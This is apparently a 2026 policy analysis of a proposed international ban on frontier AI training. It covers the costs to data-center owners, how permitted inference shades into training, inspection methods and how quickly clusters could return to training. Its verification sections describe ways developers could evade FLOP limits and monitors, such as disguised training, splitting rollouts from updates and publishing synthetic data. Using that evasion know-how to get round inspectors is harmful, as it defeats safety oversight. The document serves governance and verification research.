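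On November 20, the Nasdaq fell 5.3% and Nvidia 13.8%. WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributes the declines mainly to doubts about whether AI companies could justify their spending and to midterm victories by candidates who wanted to slow data center construction. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) also cites concern about tighter limits on chip exports. Nvidia was also dealing with the sudden downfall of its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang.

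AMD fell 13.3% that day and Broadcom 12.1%, while Anthropic, on its second day of trading, fell 9.1%. Chipmakers would be expected to fall further than Anthropic if investors mainly feared slower construction. Slower construction should help companies that already own many chips, because they would face less new competition, but CoreWeave lost 48% of its market value between October 13 and November 20. This suggests that investors doubt CoreWeave can pay its debts, although it also has many unfinished sites that construction limits would hurt.

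Regulation probably explains more of the chipmakers' losses, while doubt about revenue probably explains more of the losses at neoclouds. A training ban would affect both groups by reducing chip sales and weakening some of the neoclouds' tenants.

### Compensation under the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so it would owe market value for any data centers it seized. The research and training clusters at the five leading developers cost about $290 billion, and used chips would normally be worth less than they cost new.

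A ban that lets owners keep and use their chips is much less likely to count as a taking. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have generally weighed the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the rule. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that their owners had acquired legally, even though selling them was the most profitable use. An owner that could still sell inference would have a weaker case than the gold mine owners, who had to stop mining. Courts would therefore probably award little or nothing under a ban like MIRI's. Owners might have a separate claim if inspectors were permanently stationed on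 their sites, but the Supreme Court has said that health and safety inspections generally don't require compensation.

Congress could still choose to compensate the owners. Replacing all the income they need from the research and training clusters would cost about $290 billion in today's money, or about half that if they found new tenants at half the old rent.

### Buying capacity and restructuring debt

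Governments could instead rent the idle chips. Renting all the research and training clusters at a price that gives investors a 12% return would cost $86 billion a year, about 77 times what the Department of Energy spends on its scientific computing program. The cost would fall to $36 billion with a 10% return over six years and only the 3.1 million H100-equivalents that a ban would have freed at the end of 2025. Research agencies could use only a small part of this capacity, so the government would need other work for the chips, such as running models for schools, courts and hospitals.

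Restructuring would leave more of the cost with the lenders. Repaying CoreWeave's $46.8 billion of debt over five years at 9% interest would take about $12 billion a year, while its operations bring in roughly $10 billion a year before interest. If lenders allowed eight years at the same rate, the payments would fall to $8.5 billion a year, which CoreWeave could afford as long as all its customers kept paying. If OpenAI stopped paying, income might drop to about $8 billion, and the lenders would also have to reduce the interest or forgive some of the debt.

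If owners had borrowed half of the $1.5 trillion on the same terms, extending the loans from five to eight years would cut their payments by about $57 billion a year, but the chips would have to keep generating income for all eight years.

### Minimum-revenue guarantees

Nvidia already insures some owners against weak demand. It has committed $36 billion to rent part of neoclouds' new capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Suppose a data center needs $100 million a year and Nvidia guarantees $60 million. If customers pay only $40 million, Nvidia adds $20 million. If they pay $90 million, Nvidia adds nothing and takes a share of the $30 million above the guarantee. Lenders can count on at least $60 million a year even if the owner finds few customers.

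If Nvidia's commitments ran for six years, they would be worth at most $6 billion a year, or 7% of the $86 billion that the research and training clusters need. They would be least reliable after a ban, because Nvidia would be selling fewer chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had put some of the deals on hold after cloud companies objected to its demand to approve their customers, but Nvidia denied suspending the program.

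A government could offer owners the same kind of guarantee and would be better able to pay during an industry downturn. Guaranteeing 60% of the $86 billion would cost about $52 billion a year if the clusters found no customers, and about $12 billion if customers paid $40 billion. Like Nvidia, it could ask for a share of any revenue above the guaranteed level.

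## Where permitted work becomes training

A government that guaranteed owners' income from permitted work would have to define that work. This is difficult because developers now improve models largely by running them, and the owner of a cluster may see that a model is running but not whether the run is being used to improve a model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model first writes its own trial answers (rollouts) by ordinary inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, where somebody supplies the examples in advance.

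Developers often generate rollouts and update the weights on separate chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign whose twelve main jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts. The campaign used up to 1,920 chips for weight updates and 8,576 for inference, so about 82% of the chips did work a serving cluster could do. For the larger model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used 20 servers for rollouts and eight for updates. For the smaller model, they used about 14 times as much computing for inference as for training, partly because the update chips were underused.

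Rollouts' share of the operations can differ from their share of the chips. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the usual rule of two FLOP per parameter for each token generated and six for each token learned from, which gives rollouts 25% of the operations if the trainer uses each generated token once. The share can be much higher in practice. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counted the tokens in a run on an agent model with 8 billion parameters and found that generation took 89% of the operations and updates 11%. That split implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during rollouts for every token it learned from. One likely reason is that an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts.

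### Counting one run

Suppose a developer wants to improve an existing model with 100 billion parameters, and the trainer updates the weights on 80 billion tokens. The updates take

6 × (100 billion) × (80 billion) = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

If the run has the same proportions as the one in *Divergent Paths*, the rollouts involve about 1.94 trillion tokens and take

2 × (100 billion) × (1.94 trillion) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

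If only the updates count, the run uses less than half of MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors could approve it. If the rollouts count too, the total is 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the run is illegal. To stay within the limit, the developer could then update on only about 18 billion tokens.

The draft doesn't settle which count applies. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and list reinforcement learning as an example. The definition probably includes rollouts, since reinforcement learning can't work without them. A developer could still argue that rollouts are inference, because the model's weights stay fixed while it generates them.

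The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, are clearer. To determine whether a model belongs in the Act's highest risk class, a developer must count the computing used to generate any synthetic training data that the public can't access. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which would be a generous margin for a hard limit. A developer that reported 8 × 10²² FLOP might have used slightly more than 10²³.

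Researchers' usual records would give a regulator the lower count. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports only the operations for weight updates, because its training software doesn't report the rest. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same software and also leaves out generation.

A count of training compute can also miss most of a run if it covers only the model being trained. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers train a small model to generate ideas for a large one. Before each update, the large model writes 1,024 answers per problem, and a judge model grades every one. This takes nearly all the compute, yet the large model's weights never change. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds up the compute used for rollouts, updates and grading the answers. That total would be a better basis for a legal limit.

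The counting rule matters less for the largest developers. If Beam's chips were H100s running at 10% of their peak speed, together they would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 26 hours. The update chips alone would reach it in six days.

If rollouts counted as training, owners would lose the rent that developers now pay for reinforcement learning, which the earlier estimates of R&D compute already include. Under a looser rule, owners could keep most of that rent by renting out chips for rollouts while the developer updated the weights elsewhere. In the example, 16 H100s running at 30% of peak speed could do all the updates in about 116 days, and a cluster of that size falls just outside MIRI's monitoring. The developer would need a method that saves memory and would break the law by not asking for permission, but the data center's owner would have run only inference.

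### Training data from existing models

An existing model can also write exercises, programs or textbooks for another model to learn from. *RODS* (2026) used eight chips to train a small agent model and eight others to run a model eight times as large, which wrote new practice tasks. Each group ran for 448 chip-hours. An inspector who visited only the second group would have found a model answering requests.

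At a larger scale, generating the training data can take more computing than the training itself. A 100-billion-parameter model uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens, while training a new 8-billion-parameter model on them takes only 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The training alone is below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, but the two together exceed it. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If a treaty copied that exception, a developer could publish the 5 trillion tokens, train on them and leave four fifths of the total computing out of its count.

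Distillation is a closely related method, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model may simply supply answers, or it may score every token that the small model trains on. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives a formula for the second case. Leaving out anything the small model writes for itself, the cost is

6 × S × D + 2 × L × D,

where S and L are the numbers of parameters in the small and large models and D is the number of training tokens. With 8 billion and 100 billion parameters, the large model does 81% of the operations.

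Even this total omits the computing that produced the large model. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) leaves the large model's preparation out of its figures for the small one, and the European Commission lets developers exclude the large model's training. The exclusion is reasonable, since otherwise any model distilled from GPT-4 would exceed MIRI's limit before its own training began. But it makes the FLOP count a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

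OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so a ban on distillation would cost them little declared revenue. Enforcing the ban could cost more, because customers collecting training data are hard to tell apart from other bulk customers. Both send millions of requests, as an insurer would if it wanted ten million documents sorted overnight. Refusing suspicious bulk orders would remove some of the work that owners need to fill hours of low demand.

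### Customer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a customer changes its weights but usually takes very little computing. A bank that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of its documents, going through them three times, uses 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require permission. Many customers train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. This saves memory but not much computation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes that updating an adapter takes at least 85% of the operations needed to update the whole model, so a FLOP limit would treat the two methods almost alike.

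MIRI's definitions leave it unclear whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the post-training limit. If they don't, a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of nine times the limit. The European Commission avoids this problem by treating everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Large fine-tuning projects can greatly improve a model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and its partners retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. At August's rental price of $5.50 per chip-hour, that sum buys about 82,000 chip-hours, or 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The run would therefore have broken MIRI's post-training limit if the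 chips averaged more than about 15% of their peak speed, which is quite likely.

The company wanted a better model for law, tax and journalism. On its own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The average for general tasks also rose, from 73.5 to 76.7, although coding got worse. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected skills outside the target fields to improve. Outside researchers would need to confirm the scores, but the case suggests MIRI set its limit near the point where customizing an open model starts to produce a better general one.

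Owners would lose little rent if such projects became illegal. Even if a thousand companies each paid for one final run of this size every year, they would spend at most $450 million, compared with the $86 billion that the research and training clusters at the five leading developers need. Banning small fine-tuning jobs as well could do more damage, because a bank that can't adapt a model to its documents may buy less inference.

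### Longer reasoning and AI researchers

A finished model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out more steps or tries several answers. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* allows 128 answers per problem at inference. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, a 100-billion-parameter model uses 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem. Four million such problems use as much computation as the largest training run MIRI would permit, but that limit doesn't apply because the model's weights don't change.

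Scher and colleagues treat longer reasoning as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs, which would weaken their proposed agreement. But a cap on reasoning would be expensive for owners, because agents and long tasks are among the main reasons to expect that customers could fill the freed chips. Answers produced by longer reasoning can also become training data if a developer saves the best ones.

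When an AI agent does AI research, its own weights stay fixed while it reads papers, writes code and analyzes results, so a FLOP limit applies only to the experiments it starts. Many of those might be far too small to need permission. MIRI's draft would ban the research itself, whether a person or an AI does it. But the same agent can improve a bank's payment software or a training program, and the data center's records would look similar for both.

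The cost of banning agents from doing AI research depends on how well developers can recognize that research. If half of a developer's revenue came from programming and its filter for AI research wrongly refused 5% of that work, it would lose 2.5% of its revenue, plus its sales to AI companies. If regulators didn't trust any filter and banned programming agents altogether, the developer would lose half its revenue.

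| Work | What the chips compute | Do weights change? | Would a FLOP limit catch it? | Lawful revenue a ban would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts, grading and updates | Yes, in the updates | Depends on whether rollouts count | Rent for developers' research, but few outside sales |
| Generating training data | Answers from an existing model | Not during generation | Only if the later run has to include it | Some bulk inference |
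| Distillation | A large model's answers or scores, then updates to a small model | In the small model only | Partly; it omits the large model's training | Little declared revenue, more if developers refuse bulk orders |
| Customer fine-tuning | Updates on the customer's data | Yes, or in an adapter | Large projects only | Little rent, but possibly some later inference |
| Longer reasoning | More tokens for each request | No | No | Much of the income from agents |
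| AI research by agents | Reading, programming and analysis | Not in the agent | Only large experiments | Small with a good filter, very large without one |

### Scientific models

Many scientific models are too small for MIRI's limits to affect them. The table gives rough estimates for three weather and protein models, assuming that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The figure for MACE-MP-0 is an upper bound, calculated from about 2,600 hours on Nvidia A100 chips at full 16-bit speed. The figure for ESM3 comes from EvolutionaryScale, the company that made the model. The estimate for Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, applies the six-FLOP rule to 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

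| Model | Subject | Training FLOP | Status under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | Forces between atoms in materials | Below 3 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | About 3 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| Aurora | Weather and air pollution | About 6 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| GraphCast | Weather | About 9 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences, shapes and functions | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out |
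| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out |

The two largest models resemble language models but learn from long biological sequences instead of text. Their developers have the same reason to make them bigger as language model developers do, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably affect biology well before weather or materials science.

One test of generality comes from the European Commission, which generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission makes exceptions in both directions, depending on the range of tasks the model can do. For example, it classes a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as not general-purpose. ESM3 and Evo 2 would probably also pass as narrow models because their range of tasks is limited.

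A narrow model can still be dangerous. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, because a model trained on them might help someone design a pathogen. A regulator deciding whether to exempt such a model would need to consider that risk separately, since a test of generality doesn't measure it.

Models that start from a general language model are harder to classify. For example, the research group FutureHouse used reinforcement learning to turn an open model with 24 billion parameters into ether0, which reasons about chemistry in ordinary English. MIRI's draft permits research of this kind only if it doesn't advance general abilities. Knowing the purpose of the training isn't enough to tell whether it does, since Thomson Reuters trained a model for professional work and its general abilities improved as well. A more useful test would compare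 the model's scores on unrelated tasks before and after training. If a chemistry model had also become better at programming and planning, the regulator could treat it as a general model whatever its developer called it.

### Competing remedies

A regulator could list the uses it permits, such as translation, customer service and weather forecasting, instead of defining training. Anything new would need approval first. Programming would be hard to handle this way, because permitting it would also let in AI research, while excluding it would turn away some of the best customers. Dividing programming into finer categories would bring back the problem of defining training.

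Limits on weight updates are simpler to state. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because a number leaves less room for dispute than a description. An exemption for runs below 10²² FLOP would protect nearly all customer fine-tuning. However, limits on weight updates don't restrict improvements from longer reasoning or better use of agents. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrated on pre-training but wrote that later agreements might have to focus on post-training or inference.

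Limits on research would cover some of what a FLOP count misses, and MIRI has drafted two versions of them. The version by Scher and colleagues concentrates on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. Article VIII of the version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers improvements to frontier methods that raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". But Article II of that version excludes methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting, so a developer could keep looking for better ways to direct an existing agent.

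The main objection to research limits is that officials would have to judge ideas before anyone knew where they led. The limits would also restrict speech. The closest precedent MIRI cites is the American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. A 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb might have settled whether that law is constitutional, but the government dropped the case.

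Limits based on capability tests would target the danger most directly, and Scher and colleagues would prefer them. They chose to limit FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Testing after training may be too late, since a dangerous model would already exist and someone may copy it. Their draft reduces this risk by letting inspectors examine a model during training and pause the run. But Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages, and a developer that wants to keep training has little reason to reveal everything its model can do.

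The improvement that would reduce owners' income least would be to count every operation that contributes to a training run, including rollouts, grading and privately generated data, and to add up successive runs on the same model. Few paying customers outside AI development would notice. A similar restriction on agents would cost owners much more, because it would have to cover the programming work they most need.

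## How compliance could be checked, and what checking costs

Suppose an owner declares that a cluster of 10,000 H100s serves only three open language models. An inspector has to confirm that the declared serving took place and that the chips did nothing else. Governments would also need to know that the owner has no hidden data center elsewhere, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think that states could eventually check all of this in several independent ways, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Researchers have since tested some of these methods, mostly on single chips or in simulation.

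### Counting the chips

Inspectors would begin by visiting the site, counting the chips and installing cameras, so that nobody could move chips out unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but this would require better protection against tampering than most chips have.

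Inspectors can use an inventory to work out how much the chips could compute, though not what they compute. The 10,000 H100s provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors could confirm a log that accounts for 230,000 of them, including idle time, 10,000 would remain unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could do 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in that time, so a gap of this size every day would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 days. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

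A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 0.3% of what the cluster could do in a year at peak speed. Accounts of the cluster's computing use would have to be extremely accurate to reveal it, so inspectors also need ways to recognize training while it happens.

### Measuring power

When thousands of chips train a model together, their power use drops about once a second, each time they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this pattern in the power supply of a whole data center. In the paper's simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The false alarm rate was 1% per five-minute period, or about three false alarms a day. Combining a full day's readings reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days.

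The researchers also simulated eight kinds of disguise. A day of readings was still enough to detect 87% of the runs that used the most effective one, and in a small training experiment that disguise required 93% more computing to get the same result. The meter needs only two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp it onto an existing cable. But nobody has tried the method on a real data center, and other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

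A probe on each chip's power cable gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of one H200 ten million times a second while it trained and ran 17 language models and ran 25 other kinds of workload. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and the software detected at least 99% of it under three of them. It detected only 48 to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model, but adding another test raised this to at least 98%.

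Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording an H200's current during permitted work and setting an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and went off falsely once in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. Inspectors might ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run involves thousands at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model.

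The alarm also depends on good recordings of permitted work. In a rough check, an alarm based on recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to record over several days, supervise the recording, and regularly test the alarm on known training runs.

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, without slowing the chips or seeing customer data. The false positive rate was 3.06%, so a single check of 10,000 chips that only served users would wrongly flag about 300. When training was disguised in ways the detector had not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Accuracy stayed above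 99% for training spread over several chips, which matters more for large models. But the readings pass through software that the owner controls, so inspectors could trust them only if the chips had additional protection.

Power use is a poor guide to the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured A100s for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that, in the worst case, monitoring energy use alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip does more operations per second with less precise numbers. Letting inspectors re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced it to 5.9%. On the cluster of 10,000 H100s, that would still allow hidden work each year equal to about 19 times MIRI's limit for a single training run.

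Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognize. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, so their software would probably mistake a chip that only generates rollouts for one serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

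Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Answers to users are short pieces of text, which need little capacity. In the earlier example, two H100s produced 30 tokens every 24 milliseconds, so 128 would produce about 80,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 2.6 megabits a second, so a link of 100 megabits a second would leave plenty of room for prompts.

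Training a 100-billion-parameter model across groups, by contrast, means sending about 200 gigabytes in each exchange of updates, at 2 bytes per parameter. Each exchange would take more than four hours on the same link, and ordinary training makes one every few seconds.

The main drawback for the owner is that loading a new one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours, unless inspectors opened a faster link for the purpose. Customers who send video would also need more capacity than those who send text.

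The limit on link speed would work less well against small training runs. A group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 23 days without using the slow links. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so a link speed that prevents large runs today may not prevent them in a few years.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Inspectors can check that the declared serving was real by repeating some of it. The owner logs every request and answer, and the inspectors run a random sample through the same model on chips they trust. If 1% of the log were false, a sample of 300 entries would include at least one false entry 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample needed is the same size whether the log contains a million entries or a billion.

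Checking is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same request. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

In their own method, the inspector uses the same random seed as the owner, which is the starting number for the model's random choices. More than 98% of the inspector's tokens then match the owner's. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself. The owner does no extra computing. Checking is three to five times faster than writing the answer, because the inspector's chips can process the finished text all at once, like a prompt.

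*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that inspectors can often reproduce inference calculations exactly. They need to know the model, the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The number of requests changes constantly, but logging it takes only one extra number per step. Some software for compressed models still gives unpredictable results. An earlier way of making results repeatable reduced throughput by about 20%, whereas Cankaya used ordinary, unmodified serving software.

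Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace recomputation and keep the data secret, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparatory computation.

Recomputation confirms that the entries in a log are genuine, but not that the log is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable that carries data in or out of a cluster. Each device would record a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data is altered. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash and compare it with the log. The proposal is still a design. By the paper's estimate, developing a demonstration device would cost only about as much as employing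 a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Security processors

A more ambitious option is to attach a security processor to every AI chip. The processor would confirm what the chip had computed and could block forbidden work. *Part III* of a series on such devices (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how rival countries could come to trust them. The countries would design the devices jointly, watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the devices made. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand and a batch contained 1,000 compromised ones, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

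In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues caution that the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Governments would have to register chips that lack the device and monitor them in other ways.

| Method | What it can show | Maturity in 2026 | Works on installed chips? |
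|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and cameras | Where the chips are | Ready | Yes |
| Power meter for the whole site | Large, regular training runs | Simulated | Yes |
| Probe on each chip | Type of work | Tested on single chips | Yes, with physical access |
| Chips' own readings | Type of work | Tested on up to eight chips at once | Yes, but inspectors can't yet trust the readings |
| Slow links between groups | That large training runs are impractical | Design based on existing equipment | Yes |
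| Recomputing samples | That logged answers are genuine | Working software | Yes |
| Recording network traffic | Whether the log matches the data sent | Design | Yes |
| Security processors | What each chip computed | Design | Some versions |

Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the easiest to introduce because they need no new technology. But the researchers can't say how well the methods would work against a state that controls its employees.

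### What checking costs the owner

As calculated earlier, an H100 must rent for $1.66 an hour to break even over six years. The table shows how various checking costs would change that figure for the cluster of 10,000 chips. It assumes that the owner pays for 20 inspectors at $250,000 a year each and for enough chips to recompute 1% of the cluster's work. Because checking is at least three times faster than serving, about 33 chips would be enough. The table puts the cost of the security processors at 10% of the chip's price, the higher of two illustrative figures in Aarne and Petrie.

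| Burden on the owner | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| No checking | $1.66 |
| Four weeks of downtime to install equipment | $1.69 |
| Inspectors and recomputation | $1.74 |
| Security processors at 10% of the chip's price | $1.76 |
| The three burdens above together | $1.88 |
| A 20% loss of throughput | $2.07 |
| Two idle years before inspectors are ready | $2.64 |

If a ban increased the world's inference capacity by 38% and demand had an elasticity of one, an H100 would rent for about $2.17. The owner could then pay for the downtime, the inspectors and the security processors and still break even. At an elasticity of 0.7 the rent would be $1.89, so these costs would use up nearly all of the owner's margin. Cankaya's results suggest that the 20% loss of throughput is avoidable.

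Waiting for verification equipment is a much greater danger to owners than the checks themselves. MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify, and at either of those rents an owner couldn't recover from two idle years. Owners would benefit if governments paid to develop and test the equipment before a ban began.

Inspection would cost more per chip at small clusters. A site with 500 H100s and five inspectors would spend $2,500 per chip each year on the inspectors alone, about 12% of its income at August's rental prices. Moving those chips into a larger facility, as MIRI's draft proposes, would be cheaper.

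Customers would also have to accept that inspectors might read some of their requests. The owner would need to keep the requests until inspectors had chosen their sample, which conflicts with promises to delete data quickly. A hospital or law firm might refuse, even if the inspectors worked in a secure building and could take nothing out. If the owner lost 5% of its paid hours because of such concerns, the break-even rent would rise from $1.66 to $1.75.

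Checking could also expose trade secrets, because inspectors need a private model's weights to repeat its answers, and those weights may be the developer's most valuable property. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which the developer records intermediate results and the checker recomputes selected parts of the model inside a protected area of a processor. The method also covers fine-tuning, so inspectors might be able to use it to check permitted training jobs. Power probes don't read data directly, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have recovered a model's structure and even its weights from physical signals. Inspectors would therefore have to guard the power recordings too.

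### Why scientific work is harder to check

A cluster that serves three known models repeats the same few kinds of calculation all day, while a scientific computing center may run hundreds of programs, many of which users keep changing. When Kimpson's chip ran non-AI programs that he hadn't declared, his alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The alarm is designed to catch anything undeclared, so this was the correct result, but inspectors would have to record every new scientific program before the owner could run it.

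Software that has learned to recognize training handles this variety better. A version that Kimpson tested for comparison raised no alarms during almost an hour of the same non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether their software could distinguish training from other programs, including physical simulations. But such software would also flag a scientist training a permitted protein model, and inspectors would then have to find out how large the run was and whether an exemption covered it.

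Large simulations need fast links and alternate between calculating and exchanging data, so power readings for the whole site might look like those from training.

Recomputing a simulation is harder than recomputing an AI model's answer. One simulated year of the ICON climate model took 1.2 million chip-hours, so inspectors could repeat only short stretches from saved states. In a weather model, small rounding differences grow until two runs of the same simulation show different storms. Inspectors would have to compare the runs before that happened, or make the program add its numbers in the same order each time, which could slow it down.

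The code may also be private. Inspectors can download and test an open language model, but a drug company may keep its software and the molecules it is studying secret. It would have to either let inspectors examine them in a secure facility or, if the rules allowed, do the work on its own cluster.

The cost of checking would therefore fall mostly on small and unusual projects. Suppose an inspector needs two days to review and record a new program, at a cost of $2,000. That adds about 1% to the cost of the $160,000 drug search described earlier, and approving later searches with the same program would cost almost nothing. If a student wants to try a new method for 100 chip-hours, the computing would cost $300 at August's rent, and the review would cost nearly seven times as much.

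## Whether owners and governments would return to training

Inspectors can reveal that a cluster has gone back to training, but governments then need time to respond, and a large cluster leaves them little. If 100,000 H100s each run at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would reach the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds,

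or about seven hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, would take about 145 days. Rebuilding a dismantled industry might instead take the decade or more that Scher and colleagues estimate.

### How long a return would take

The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily other states and the police could find such a site.

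| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days | Easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 10 months | 400 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | Legal to own without monitoring |

A site with 1,000 chips might stay hidden and could exceed MIRI's limit within a month, but it couldn't train a model to match the largest of 2025 in any useful time. The quickest way to build a frontier model would be to use the large clusters that everyone already knows about.

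These times cover only the computation for one successful training run, not the experiments, data preparation and failed attempts that use most of a developer's research computing. A developer that had obeyed a ban for several years would have to repeat some of that work, perhaps with staff who had moved to other jobs. If inspectors had slowed the links between groups of chips, technicians would also have to rewire the halls. The owner of 100,000 chips would therefore probably need closer to a year than 145 days to return to frontier training.

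Other omissions make the times too long. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, so they think 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years rather than five. On those assumptions, the 145-day run would take 59 days. A government planning to break the agreement could also collect data and write code in advance without using any monitored chips.

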